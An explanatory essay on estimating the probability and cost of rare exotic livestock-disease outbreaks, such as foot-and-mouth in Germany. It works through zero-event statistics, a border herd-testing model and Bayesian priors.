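# Planning for rare exotic-disease outbreaks when their probability and cost are unknown

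## Exotic diseases and the missing base rate

An exotic animal disease is one that is not normally present in a country. Foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious viral infection of cattle, pigs, sheep and other cloven-hoofed animals, is exotic in the United Kingdom. Bovine tuberculosis, which circulates in British herds year after year, is endemic. An incursion is the arrival of an exotic disease in a country or region, whether or not the disease then spreads. Some incursions end in the herd where they began, while others become epidemics. The British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001 led to the culling of 6.5 million animals, according to *Buffaloed in Brandenburg* (Eschbaumer, Staubach and colleagues, 2026), a study of a much smaller German outbreak.

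Governments have to spend money on these diseases before they arrive. In England, the Department for Environment, Food & Rural Affairs (Defra) and its Animal & Plant Health Agency make most of the decisions, which include spending on border checks, surveillance within the country, vaccines and response capacity. *Resilience to animal diseases* (2025), a review by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes the state of each. Inspectors physically check around 5% of imported live animals, at the customer's premises, although the government had meant to check all of them at border posts by late 2024. The agency cut its regional veterinary centres from 15 to eight between 2014 and 2018, and its laboratories now test fewer samples from suspect animals. Vaccine supply depends largely on what manufacturers find worth making, and Defra has no long-term plan for shortages.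 When an outbreak starts, the agency moves staff over from routine work, but a fifth of its vet posts were vacant in April 2025, and its contracts with private practices would bring in about 100 more vets.

All of these precautions cost money in years when no disease arrives. The usual way to judge whether a precaution is worth its price is to multiply the probability of an outbreak by the damage it would do. The probability comes from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened per unit of time in a relevant class of past cases. A car insurer, for example, has data on millions of driver-years. It cannot predict which drivers will crash next year, but it can estimate accurately what share of them will, so crashes are a known risk.

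Exotic diseases have no reliable base rate. In *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, Troffaes and Gosling (2011) tried to calculate how many animals in an imported herd a border inspector should test, and found exact probabilities very hard to obtain. Outbreaks of any one exotic disease are rare or have never happened, new strains can change the odds quickly, and the costs are about as hard to estimate. Troffaes and Gosling call the uncertainty severe, by which they mean that the evidence does not support a single probability distribution over the outcomes. This is still not total ignorance, because even a short record with no outbreaks rules out some possibilities.

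### What a clear record allows

Before 2025, Germany last detected foot-and-mouth disease on 31 January 1988, according to *World Organisation for Animal Health Reports Recurrence of Foot-and-Mouth Disease in Germany* (2025), a notice from the American Association of Swine Veterinarians (AASV). The country then went 36 full calendar years, 1989 to 2024, without a recorded case. In early January 2025, three of the 14 water buffalo on a small farm just outside Berlin died within two days, and the national reference laboratory confirmed foot-and-mouth disease on 10 January.

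A planner estimating the annual rate at the end of 2024 would have used the standard Poisson model, which assumes that outbreaks occur independently at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in n years is then e^(−λn). For 36 years, this probability is as follows.

| True average rate | Chance of 36 clear years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 years | 0.07% |
| 1 in 12 years | 5% |
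| 1 in 20 years | 17% |
| 1 in 50 years | 49% |
| 1 in 500 years | 93% |

A rate of one outbreak every five years is hard to defend. The record is compatible with one every 20 years or one every 500, and those two rates would justify very different budgets.

Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate that would have given a clear run only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so the limit is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. If n operations pass without a disaster, and n is above 30, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n. With years in place of operations, Germany's 36 clear years allow a rate of up to about 8% a year, or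 one outbreak every 12 years. Rates above the limit would make the record surprising, but the limit doesn't show which of the rates below it are more likely.

The UK's National Risk Register puts the chance of a major outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at no more than 5% over five years, and does the same for three other animal diseases. By the rule of three, a country would need about 290 years without an outbreak to support a limit that low. The figure may well be reasonable, since the register's scenario is a major outbreak that spreads undetected at the start, which should be rarer than an incursion, but nobody can have reached it by counting outbreaks alone.

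The Berlin outbreak raised the count from zero to one, but the annual rate is still very uncertain. One event in 37 years gives a best estimate of 1 in 37, or 2.7% a year. The 95% interval runs from about 1 in 1,460 years to 1 in 7 years, a factor of 220. At the lower rate, the chance of one or more outbreaks in 37 years would have been only 2.5% (an expected count of 0.0253), and at the upper rate, the chance of one or none would have been 2.5% (an expected count of 5.57). Dividing these expected counts by 37 gives the annual rates.

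The 8% and the 1 in 7 are not quite comparable. The rule of three puts its whole 5% error on one side, since a rate cannot fall below zero, while the interval for one event puts 2.5% on each side. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, explains in its guide *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* that its program keeps 2.5% at the top even when the count is zero. Calculated that way, the German upper limit was about 10% a year before the outbreak and 15% afterwards. The one-event interval also treats the 37 years as a span fixed in advance, although the outbreak itself ended the span. Analysing the wait between two outbreaks instead lowers the upper limit to about 1 in 10 and leaves the lower limit unchanged.

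More events would narrow the interval, but they come slowly. Ten outbreaks in 370 years would give a range from about 1 in 77 to 1 in 20, which a planner could use. That record would have to start in the 1650s, when the cattle trade was too different from today's to be a useful guide.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn against treating the upper limit as the estimate, as a cautious official might do by planning for 8%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, they argue that an upper bound chosen to be safe can backfire when used in a further calculation, and that "it is better to be candid than conservative". One problem, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, is that the pessimism compounds when several bounds are combined. If ten exotic diseases have each gone unseen for 36 years, adding their ten limits of 8.3% gives 0.83 outbreaks a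 year. But the ten together have also produced no outbreaks in 36 years, so the rule of three applied to the total gives a limit of 8.3% for all ten combined. The sum overstates the limit tenfold, and a planner who used it to set the size of a general reserve of vets would overspend every year.

### Which events to count

So far the count has covered one disease in one country, but the statistics don't require that scope. A planner could instead count foot-and-mouth disease across Europe, or every exotic disease in Germany. Choosing what to count is called the reference-class problem, and the choice can change the estimate more than the method of calculation does.

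Pooling countries seems like an easy way to get more data. The pig-industry news site 3tres3 reports in *Germany's first case of FMD in 37 years affects water buffalo* (2025) that Europe's previous outbreak was in Bulgaria in 2011. The 13 outbreak-free years from 2012 to 2024, across about 30 countries, give about 390 country-years. This lowers the upper limit to about 0.8% a year for each country, a tenth of the figure from Germany alone.

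*Global resurgence and geographic expansion of SAT1 foot-and-mouth disease* (Aravindan and Goggolidou, 2026) lists outbreaks in Germany on 9 January 2025, Hungary on 3 March and Slovakia on 20 March, followed by Cyprus and Greece in early 2026. Even at the upper limit of the pooled rate, the chance of three or more affected countries in one year was under 0.2%. Slovakia's outbreak was probably linked to Hungary's, so it may be fairer to count two incursions, which raises the chance to about 2%. The German agriculture ministry reports no evidence of any link between the German and Hungarian outbreaks (BMEL, *Germany free again from foot-and-mouth disease (FMD)*). Either way, the pooled upper limit looks too low. The calculation assumed that 30 countries share one rate and that their outbreaks are independent. But Cyprus and the Greek island of Lesvos lie close to Turkey, where the virus was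 already circulating, and outbreaks in neighbouring countries tend to come in waves.

Even which outbreaks to count is open to dispute. Aravindan and Goggolidou count seven European outbreaks between 2016 and 2020, but according to the news report, Europe had none in those years. Presumably the two sources define Europe's borders differently.

Pooling diseases changes the base rate more drastically. Defra reported outbreaks of exotic disease in 16 of the past 20 years, and England had highly pathogenic avian influenza in six consecutive years from 2020, according to the National Audit Office. An exotic outbreak is therefore close to an annual event, while a major outbreak of any one of the four diseases on the risk register is officially a remote chance. The two rates bear on different decisions. The combined rate matters for deciding how many vets and laboratories are needed, because they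 can switch from one disease to another.

A vaccine is far more specific. Foot-and-mouth virus comes in seven serotypes, varieties told apart by the antibodies they provoke, and immunity to one often gives little protection against another. The central European outbreaks of 2025 were serotype O, while those in Cyprus and Greece were SAT1, a serotype historically associated with Africa. Cyprus had never recorded SAT1, and Greece had last recorded it in 1962. A Cypriot official deciding in 2025 whether to stock SAT1 vaccine therefore had no cases to count. In this field, a reference class contains fewer cases the more closely it fits the decision.

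### Incursions that leave no record

A base rate also depends on outbreaks being detected. The Berlin case nearly went undetected for longer, possibly for good. Eschbaumer and colleagues infer that the virus reached the herd in the second half of December 2024. The first two buffalo died on 5 January, and a rendering lorry took the carcasses away on the 8th before anyone had sampled them. The virus came to light because the owner took the third carcass to the state laboratory. By then all 11 surviving animals had antibodies, and the sores on their mouths and feet were already healing.

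The farm had few links to others. In the researchers' simulations of an outbreak starting in that herd, the infection stayed there in 23.7% of runs when the authorities also culled susceptible animals within a kilometre. Those runs assume a response, so they do not show that the virus would have died out without one. But if a third carcass had gone unsampled, the incursion could have ended without entering any database. The investigation did not settle how the virus got in, and contaminated food waste and deliberate introduction both remain possible.

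If the authorities detect only a fraction p of incursions, the recorded count estimates pλ rather than the true rate λ. If they miss half, the true rate is twice the recorded one. For a full epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease, p must be close to one. It could be much lower for incursions that die out, which matter for setting the level of border testing because each is a failure at the border that happened to do little harm. *Systemic modelling applied to studying outbreaks of exotic animal diseases*, a thesis on Defra's policy for such outbreaks, identifies the shortage of data on how diseases get in as an obstacle to better policy and uses predictive models to fill the gap.

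Reporting rules differ by disease as well. In 2026 a midge-borne cattle virus related to Shamonda virus, previously known from Africa and Asia, spread through several European countries. It is not notifiable in Ireland or the EU, according to the British Agriculture Bureau's *Novel Shamonda-like orthobunyavirus in Ireland*, and countries tested for it in different ways. As a result, Bovine Veterinarian's *Shamonda-Like Virus Spreads Across European Livestock* could give only a patchwork of national and regional counts. It is still unclear when the virus reached Europe, according to the *Shamonda virus* notice from the Friedrich-Loeffler-Institut, Germany's federal animal health institute.

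### Diseases that nobody was counting

The same virus had no recorded history in Germany. The sick cattle had fever and diarrhoea and gave less milk, which at first suggested Schmallenberg virus, first found in Germany in 2011. The Friedrich-Loeffler-Institut's *FLI detects a new orthobunyavirus of the Simbu serogroup (“Shamonda-like”) in cattle* reports that tests for Schmallenberg, bluetongue and other known infections were negative, and that only sequencing identified the relative of Shamonda. Within weeks, Wernike, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) reported in *Two incursions, two viruses* a second, genetically distinct variant in German cattle, whose genome and regional distribution suggested a separate introduction. Two incursions in one season, after none on record, are hard to reconcile with a model of independent arrivals at a steady low rate.

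Shamonda virus has been known since the 1960s, so in the spring of 2026 a planner could have claimed 60 years without an arrival and an upper limit of 5% a year. But the planner would first have had to think of Shamonda, out of all the livestock viruses of Africa and Asia. After the event, it is easy to define a class, "new viruses of the Schmallenberg group in Germany", and count three arrivals between 2011 and 2026. Nobody had a reason to define that class before its first member arrived, and a count that starts with an event tends to overestimate the rate. A broader class, such as any previously unknown livestock disease, avoids this problem but combines mild infections with ruinous ones. When British government experts tried in late 2009 to estimate the annual cost of exotic outbreaks, the possibility of an unknown disease was a major source of their uncertainty, according to Troffaes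 and Gosling.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

More data on past outbreaks can reduce uncertainty about how often they occur on average, but not the chance variation in how many occur in a given period. Even if Germany's true rate of foot-and-mouth outbreaks were known to be exactly 1 in 37 years, the next decade would have a 76% chance of no outbreak, a 21% chance of one, and a 3% chance of two or more. A planner can budget for this variation as an insurer does.

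The rate is not known, however. The chance of at least one outbreak in ten years is 0.7% at the bottom of the German interval and 78% at the top. That spread reflects lack of knowledge, and it doesn't include doubts about whether Germany was the right reference class, whether the count was complete, or whether the rate has stayed constant. Better surveillance, a longer record or good expert judgement could narrow it, but a government has to set this year's spending on vets and vaccines in the meantime.

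There are four main views on how to plan for an outbreak whose probability is unknown. One is to estimate the probability anyway, by combining counts, expert judgment and models, and choose the option with the smallest expected loss (the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities). Supporters of info-gap theory would set the largest acceptable expected loss, then choose the option that can tolerate the most error in the estimate without exceeding it. Supporters of imprecise probabilities use a set of probability distributions, and one of their main rules is to discard an option only when a single alternative does better under every distribution in the set. The fourth view is to work out how likely an outbreak would have to be for a precaution to pay for itself, and to commit money in stages as evidence comes in.

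## A worked example on testing imported animals

Troffaes and Gosling applied the first three of these approaches to the same small decision. A herd of 250 animals arrives at the border, and the planner must choose how many of them, m, to test for an exotic disease. If any test is positive, officials destroy the whole herd. Otherwise, the herd enters the country, along with any infection the tests missed.

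The model was adapted from one for inspecting shipping containers. In *Robust detection protocols for uncertain introductions of invasive species*, Moffitt, Stranlund and Osteen (2008) complained that port inspections generally ignored economics, and looked for rules that would still work when nobody knew how likely an invasive species was to arrive. They assumed that tests were perfect and that destroying a shipment cost nothing. Troffaes and Gosling allowed for testing errors and included the cost of destroying a herd. They also replaced the unknown number of infested items, which makes the optimisation awkward, with the probability r that any one animal is infected.

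### The inputs

| Input | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in the herd | n | 250 |
| Animals tested | m | the planner's choice |
| Cost of testing | c(m) | 1,000(m − 1)² |
| Cost of destroying the herd | t | 100,000 (400 per animal) |
| Cost of a missed infection | a | 10 million |
| Sensitivity of the test | p | 0.9999 |
| Specificity of the test | q | 0.999 |

The costs are in "utiles", an abstract unit of loss, so only their relative sizes matter. Missing an infection is as bad as destroying 100 herds. Troffaes and Gosling are fairly confident of the herd size and of the costs of testing and destruction, but they consider the other values uncertain and fix them to keep the example simple.

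The cost of testing rises steeply, from 81,000 for ten animals to 576,000 for 25. *Robust Inspection for Invasive Species with a Limited Budget* (Moffitt, Stranlund and colleagues, 2006), which presents an earlier port model by some of the same researchers, also assumes that each extra inspection costs more than the last. This could be realistic if inspectors are scarce and animals have to wait at the border. But in this example, testing 101 animals costs 10 million, as much as the outbreak the tests are meant to prevent, and testing all 250 costs 62 million, so a planner would never test the whole herd.

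Sensitivity is the probability that an infected animal tests positive. At a sensitivity of 0.9999, the test misses one infected animal in 10,000. Specificity is the probability that a healthy animal tests negative. At a specificity of 0.999, one healthy animal in 1,000 falsely tests positive.

A single false alarm is enough to condemn a herd, so even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 matters when inspectors test many animals. If they tested all 250 animals in a healthy herd, the chance that every test came back negative would be 0.999^250, or 0.78. They would therefore destroy 22% of healthy herds, compared with 1% if they ran only ten tests per herd. If one animal in 1,000 is infected, true and false positives are about equally common, so even a correct procedure would often leave officials unsure whether a positive result was real.

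### From infected animals to expected loss

Suppose for now that the planner knows how many animals in the herd are infected, and call this number d. The inspectors choose m animals at random. The chance that exactly z of the infected animals end up in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution, the standard formula for drawing without replacement:

Pr(z | d) = C(d, z) × C(n − d, m − z) / C(n, m)

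Here C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. With one infected animal and ten tests, the formula reduces to 10/250, so the chance of picking the infected animal is 4%.

The herd passes only if every animal in the sample tests negative. For the z infected animals, this means that the test has to fail each time, and for the m − z healthy ones, it has to work each time. The probability of both is (1 − p)^z × q^(m − z). Multiplying it by the chance of drawing z infected animals, then adding up over all possible values of z, gives the overall chance P that the herd passes. The expected loss is then:

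L(m, d) = c(m) + t(1 − P) + aP

The planner always pays for the tests, pays for a destroyed herd with probability 1 − P, and pays for an outbreak with probability P. If the herd is healthy, the outbreak term is zero. The formula gives the following results for ten tests.

| Infected animals in the herd | Chance that the sample contains none of them | Chance that the herd passes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
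| 0 | 100% | 99.0% | 82,000 |
| 1 | 96% | 95.0% | 9.59 million |
| 5 | 81% | 80.6% | 8.16 million |
| 25 | 34% | 33.8% | 3.53 million |

The most expensive herd is the one with a single infected animal. Ten tests will probably miss that animal, and the cost in the model is 10 million whether one infected animal goes undetected or 25 do. Even when inspectors do stop such a herd, about a fifth of the time it is only because a healthy animal tested positive.

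In practice, the planner doesn't know d. Troffaes and Gosling assume that each animal is infected with probability r, independently of the others, so that d follows a binomial distribution:

Pr(d | r) = C(n, d) × r^d × (1 − r)^(n − d)

If r is 1 in 1,000, a herd of 250 has a 77.9% chance of containing no infected animals, a 19.5% chance of containing one, and a 2.6% chance of containing more. Weighting the loss for each d by these probabilities gives L(m | r), the expected loss from testing m animals when the infection probability is r.

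Independence allows a shortcut. Each tested animal gives a negative result with probability (1 − r)q + r(1 − p), so the herd passes with probability A = [(1 − r)q + r(1 − p)]^m. The chance that the herd is entirely healthy and also passes is B = (1 − r)^n × q^m. An outbreak follows when a herd passes without being healthy, which has probability A − B. Therefore:

L(m | r) = c(m) + t(1 − A) + a(A − B)

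With ten tests and r at 1 in 1,000, the planner pays 81,000 for testing and expects to lose about 2,000 from destroyed herds and 2.09 million from outbreaks, a total of 2.18 million. Going from ten tests to 25 would cost another 495,000 but reduce the expected outbreak loss by only 175,000. If r were 1 in 200, the same 15 extra tests would reduce that loss by about 770,000 and be well worth the money. The planner cannot tell from the evidence which of these values of r is closer to the truth.

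### Independence as the worst case

The independence assumption is false for a contagious disease. Troffaes and Gosling expect infected animals to be clustered in the same herds, and they defend independence as a worst case. At the other extreme, one infected animal would infect the rest of its herd. Either all 250 animals or none would then be infected, and a single test would almost always show which.

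Infected herds are much harder to detect if animals are infected independently. When r is 1 in 1,000, 88% of infected herds contain exactly one infected animal, and ten tests per herd miss about 95% of infected herds. Infected herds are also more common for the same r, making up 22% of all herds, compared with only 0.1% if infection were all or nothing. A planner who assumes independence will therefore tend to overestimate the danger and may pay for more tests than necessary.

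This defence relies on the inspectors choosing animals at random. If they test the ten nearest the gate, they could miss a group of sick animals at the back, and clustering would then make detection harder. Troffaes and Gosling do not model where infected animals are in the herd, but they note that doing so could lead to better ways of choosing which animals to test.

### Limits of the model

Troffaes and Gosling admit that tests this good are generally unrealistic, though they had called the same values reasonable in an earlier conference version of the paper. They give examples that come close. The makers of an antibody test for caprine arthritis-encephalitis, a viral disease of goats, claim a sensitivity and specificity above 99.5%, and researchers have estimated near-perfect values for a genetic test for parasites in fish. Most test developers aim for high specificity at the expense of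 sensitivity, but a government screening imported animals would prefer the reverse, because a missed infection costs far more than a false alarm.

Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, reused the model with weaker tests, setting the average sensitivity at 0.85 and the average specificity at 0.90. The lower sensitivity makes little difference when the sample is small. If one animal in the herd is infected and inspectors test ten, the chance that they pick it and the test detects it falls from 4% to 3.4%. The lower specificity matters much more. If it were exactly 0.90, ten tests on a healthy herd would give at least one false alarm 65% of the time. No government could destroy two-thirds of its healthy imports, so officials would presumably retest a positive animal before acting. The model leaves out this step.

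The model also requires a test for the disease. Troffaes and Gosling intend it to cover unknown diseases as well as known ones, but it is hard to imagine a test for an unknown disease with a sensitivity of 0.9999. Tests for known infections missed Germany's Shamonda-like virus. For a disease like that, the true sensitivity of border testing may be close to zero, and inspectors would have to rely on spotting sick animals.

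The example also simplifies by using a single outbreak cost. A missed infection could die out at little cost or, like the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, cost the UK government £2.6 billion. Using one figure is acceptable because the expected loss depends only on the average cost of a missed infection, and a higher average would justify more testing. But the average is very uncertain, and it should probably rise with the number of infected animals that get through. If it did, heavily infected herds would look worse than they do in the table above.

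Iskandar let the outbreak cost vary between 5 million and 20 million and the infection probability between 0.0002 and 0.0032. With ten tests and inputs assumed to be independent, the median of the expected loss could be anywhere from 0.3 million to 2.9 million. Iskandar mainly wanted to know whether the inputs might be linked, for example if the diseases most likely to arrive were also the most expensive. Across 11 sets of assumptions about such links, the upper end of that range only varied between 2.9 million and 3.1 million. Most of the uncertainty about the loss therefore comes from not knowing the inputs, and much less from not knowing how they are related.

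The cost of testing m animals is c(m) = 1,000(m − 1)², so, oddly, testing one animal is free but testing none costs 1,000. The 1,000 was probably a fixed cost originally. In the 2006 port model, inspecting n ships cost 1,000 + 100n² − 100n, so a port paid 1,000 whether it inspected one ship or none, and more for each additional ship. The herd formula expands to 1,000 − 2,000m + 1,000m², and at m = 1 the middle term cancels the other two. The conference version restricted the formula to one or more tests but still reported results for zero, and the journal version dropped the restriction.

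As a result, testing one animal always costs at least 900 less than testing none, even if the herd is certain to be healthy. The planner saves the 1,000 charge and takes on a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a herd worth 100,000, which costs 100 on average. With more natural prices of zero for no tests and 1,000 for one, testing none would be cheaper whenever r was below about 1 in 11,000. The oddity hardly matters at the infection probabilities that Troffaes and Gosling plotted, which start at 1 in 10,000, but it affects any method that has to allow for values of r close to zero.

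## The case for estimating a probability and minimising expected loss

A Bayesian planner would assign probabilities to the possible values of r, the unknown infection probability, and then choose the number of tests with the smallest expected loss. One argument for doing so is that an official who refuses to estimate r still has to choose a number of tests, and so acts as if some estimate were right. At the prices in the worked example, testing exactly ten animals is the cheapest policy only if r is between about 1 in 680 and 1 in 600, and testing a single animal is the cheapest only if r is below about 1 in 11,000. Stating the estimate at least lets other people check it against the evidence.

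An official's decision to test ten animals doesn't prove much about their beliefs on its own, since they might test ten because only one vet is on duty. Bayesians therefore also argue from what goes wrong when a person's choices are inconsistent.

### The coherence arguments

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed inferring people's beliefs from the bets they would accept. Suppose an official values a ticket paying £100 if the next exotic outbreak is foot-and-mouth disease at £20, a similar ticket for bluetongue at £30, and a ticket covering both diseases at £60. A bookmaker could sell the official the combined ticket for £60 and buy the two single tickets from the official for £50 in total. Whichever disease comes next, the payouts cancel and the official loses £10. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that if a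 person's valuations break the rules of probability, bets that each seem fair to that person can together guarantee a loss.

An agriculture ministry can waste money if its teams use different probabilities for the same outbreak. If the border team puts the annual chance of foot-and-mouth disease at 5%, it will pay up to £50,000 a year for a measure that would cut the damage from an outbreak by £1 million. If the vaccine team puts the chance at 1%, it will turn down an equally effective measure that costs £20,000 a year. The ministry could get the same protection for less by moving money from the border team to the vaccine team.

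Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, started from preferences between options instead of bets. One of Savage's postulates is that a person can rank any two options, and that the rankings never run in a circle. Another comes from the sure-thing principle. In Savage's example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win, so he should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage proved that anyone who obeys all seven postulates behaves as if they had a probability for every possible state of the world and were maximising expected utility. If losses are measured in units of utility, this is the same as minimising expected loss. Savage's main use for the postulates was to "police my own decisions for consistency".

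But a consistent planner can still be badly wrong. An official who is sure that one animal in a million is infected and another who is sure it is one in ten can both satisfy every postulate. The economist Ken Binmore makes this objection in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017). He adds that Savage meant the theory only for "small worlds", in which people can work out in advance how they would respond to anything they might learn. Savage did call it "utterly ridiculous" to plan a whole life this way. The inspection problem is small enough, with 251 possible numbers of tests and 251 possible numbers of infected animals, but planning for a disease that nobody has identified is not. However, Binmore does not object to using a prior (a probability distribution representing beliefs before new data) if similar priors have worked well in similar situations.

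### A prior for the infection probability

Troffaes and Gosling describe beliefs about r with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that has two parameters, α and β:

Mean = α / (α + β)

Standard deviation = √[mean × (1 − mean) / (α + β + 1)]

The prior carries about as much information as a sample of α + β animals of which α were infected. For example, if a planner's best estimate of r is 0.0008, with a standard deviation of 0.001, then α = 0.64 and β = 797.7, which is roughly equivalent to a sample of 798 animals with 0.64 infected.

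The planner updates the prior by adding the number of infected animals found to α and the number of healthy ones to β. Suppose inspectors test ten animals in each of 80 herds and all 800 are healthy. The sum α + β doubles to about 1,598 while α stays at 0.64, so the mean falls by half, to 0.0004. Another 800 healthy animals would lower it only to 0.00027. If one of the first 800 had been infected, the mean would have risen to 0.0010.

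Researchers already use this method on diseases that are present. In *Bayesian Modeling of Bovine Tuberculosis Prevalence for Enhanced Estimation and Control*, the estimate from each round of herd tests becomes the prior for the next. Ecologists have also used Bayesian models to judge whether an eradication has succeeded. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* cites feral pigs on Santa Cruz Island, California, and foxes on Phillip Island, Australia, as examples.

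The arithmetic for the 80 herds assumes perfect tests and, again, independent infections. If infection is clustered in herds, the information from the 800 animals is closer to that from 80 independent animals, one for each herd. The review therefore treats cattle populations as having four levels (country, region, herd and animal), which a model should reflect. The inspections are also of little use for estimating next year's r if a new strain has started to spread in the exporting country.

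### Choosing the number of tests

To find the best number of tests, the planner averages L(m | r) over the prior and picks the m with the lowest average. Troffaes and Gosling did this for four priors, which they chose to cover a range of reasonable beliefs about a rare disease. All four have a standard deviation of 0.001.

| Prior mean of r | α | α + β | Best number of tests | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
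| 0.0002 | 0.04 | 199 | 2 | 316,000 |
| 0.0004 | 0.16 | 399 | 3 | 738,000 |
| 0.0008 | 0.64 | 798 | 6 | 1.57 million |
| 0.0016 | 2.55 | 1,596 | 10 | 3.00 million |

The planner keeps adding tests until the next one would cost more than it saves. With a prior mean of 0.0016, the tenth test costs 17,000 and reduces the other expected losses by about 18,200. The eleventh would cost 19,000 and reduce them by about 18,100, so the planner stops at ten. Most of the saving comes from the chance that the extra animal is infected and tests positive. About 2,900 of it comes from false alarms, because some of the herds that officials destroy after a false alarm turn out to be infected.

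Because every loss is on one scale, the planner can also compare testing with other precautions. Under the same prior, testing ten animals instead of one saves a net 85,000 per herd. A faster response that halved the damage from outbreaks would save about 1.5 million per herd, so the planner should look into that first.

The example's figures also imply that destroying every herd on arrival, without testing, would be cheaper than any testing policy. It would cost 100,000 per herd, less than a third of the expected loss from the best testing policy, even under the most optimistic of the four priors. The priors imply that between 3% and 31% of herds contain an infected animal, and because an outbreak costs 100 times as much as a herd, destroying them all is cheaper once the share exceeds about 1%. Troffaes and Gosling do not consider this option. Countries do import live animals, so presumably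 infected herds are much rarer than these priors imply, outbreaks are cheaper on average, or the trade is worth more than the price of the animals. A Bayesian would treat this conflict between the example and actual practice as a reason to revise the inputs. But as Savage admitted, the theory gives no guidance on which of several inconsistent beliefs to give up.

### How much depends on the prior

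The main objection to the Bayesian solution is that it depends heavily on a prior that the planner has little evidence for. With ten tests, the loss exceeds 181,000 (the price of the tests plus a destroyed herd) only if an infected herd gets through, so the chance of a loss above 181,000 is the chance of an outbreak. Troffaes and Gosling calculated this chance for a wider set of priors, with means that included 0.0032, and the table below shows some of their results.

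| α + β | Mean 0.0002 | Mean 0.0004 | Mean 0.0008 | Mean 0.0016 | Mean 0.0032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0% | 5.8% | 11.3% | 21.1% | 37.1% |
| 800 | 4.0% | 7.9% | 15.0% | 27.6% | 46.6% |
| 3,200 | 4.5% | 8.7% | 16.6% | 30.1% | 50.1% |

The chance of an outbreak ranges from 3% to 50%, although the planner does the same thing in every case. Nearly all the variation comes from the prior mean. Making the mean 16 times larger multiplies the chance by 11 or 12, whereas making the prior 16 times stronger, by raising α + β from 200 to 3,200, multiplies it by 1.5 at most. A planner therefore needs to worry much more about the best estimate of r than about how confident to be in it.

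A record with no outbreaks doesn't bring the four priors closer together in relative terms, as the next table shows, even though Bayesians often reply that different priors converge as evidence comes in. Savage showed that a person who makes enough observations can expect to end up nearly certain of the true value.

| Prior mean of r | Mean after 800 healthy animals | Best number of tests after that | Mean if one of the 800 was infected |
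|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.00004 | 1 | 0.00104 |
| 0.0004 | 0.00013 | 2 | 0.00097 |
| 0.0008 | 0.00040 | 3 | 0.00103 |
| 0.0016 | 0.00107 | 7 | 0.00148 |

The highest mean starts at eight times the lowest. After 800 healthy animals it is 27 times the lowest, and with more negative tests the ratio would approach 64, because healthy animals add nothing to α and the highest α is 64 times the lowest. The absolute gap shrinks, and every planner would run fewer tests than before, but the pessimist would still run seven and the optimist one.

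Finding a single infected animal would have a much larger effect. It would add one to every α, so the highest mean would be only about 1.5 times the lowest, and the three lower priors would all lead to seven tests. But with a rare disease, inspectors might take decades to find one.

The planner also cannot avoid the problem by choosing a prior that expresses no information. Statisticians have several candidates, including the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), and Winkler and colleagues found that these give quite different answers when an event has never happened. In the inspection problem, after 800 healthy animals, the uniform prior leads to eight tests and the Jeffreys prior to five. Both priors also make r as likely to be above 50% as below it, which is absurd for animals that arrive with health certificates.

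### Borrowing from similar diseases

Another response is to base the prior on diseases that resemble the one in question. In a hierarchical model, each disease has its own rate, but all the rates come from a common distribution, which is estimated from the whole group. Suppose similar diseases arrive once every 20 years on average, and the variation in their rates gives this average the same weight as 20 years of observation. A disease that has not arrived in 36 years would then have an estimated rate of 1 in 56 years, based on one expected arrival in the group's 20 years and none in its own 36. A disease with three arrivals in 36 years would have an estimated rate of 4 in 56 years, or 1 in 14. If the rates in the group were more alike, the group average would have more weight.

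Partial pooling handles the reference-class problem better than pooling all the diseases or treating each one separately, because the data help determine how much to pool. *Global prevalence and epidemiological dynamics of bovine ephemeral fever* uses it to inform estimates for countries with few samples with data from countries with many. *Systematic Review and Modelling of Age-Dependent Prevalence of Toxoplasma gondii* goes further, estimating the prevalence of a common parasite in European countries with no data at all.

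Those models were fitted to plenty of positive tests. A group of exotic diseases might have had only a handful of arrivals in total, which is too few to show how much their rates differ, so the planner would need another prior for the spread of the rates. Savage saw a related difficulty with putting probabilities on probabilities. Averaging over the upper level gives a single probability again, and if the planner is unsure about the upper level too, there is no obvious point at which to stop adding levels. Someone also has to decide which diseases are similar. Even so, a hierarchical prior comes closest to meeting Binmore's condition, because the planner can test it by leaving out one disease at a time and checking how well the data on the others predict it.

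### Asking experts for a prior

Experts may know things that outbreak counts don't show, such as how well an exporting country controls disease. Winkler and colleagues find it fairly easy to ask an expert for a best estimate and a value the expert is 95% sure is too high, then fit a Beta distribution to the two answers. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, which replaces one that caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. An expert might take 0.15% as the best estimate for the new agent and be 95% sure that the true rate is below 0.75%. The fitted prior carries only as much weight as data showing 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. After 167 patients with no reaction, the estimated risk falls to 0.022%, far below the 1.8% upper limit from the rule of three.

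Experts' priors for endemic diseases can draw on surveys. *Bayesian Assessment of True Prevalence of Paratuberculosis Infection in Dairy Herds*, on a chronic bowel disease of cattle, bases its priors for Hungary on a national screening programme. An exotic disease has no such survey, so the prior depends on the experts' judgement, and how accurate that judgement has been is a separate empirical question. If one expert's best estimate is 0.0002 and another's is 0.0016, eliciting their priors makes the disagreement explicit but does not resolve it, and years of inspections that find no disease might not either.

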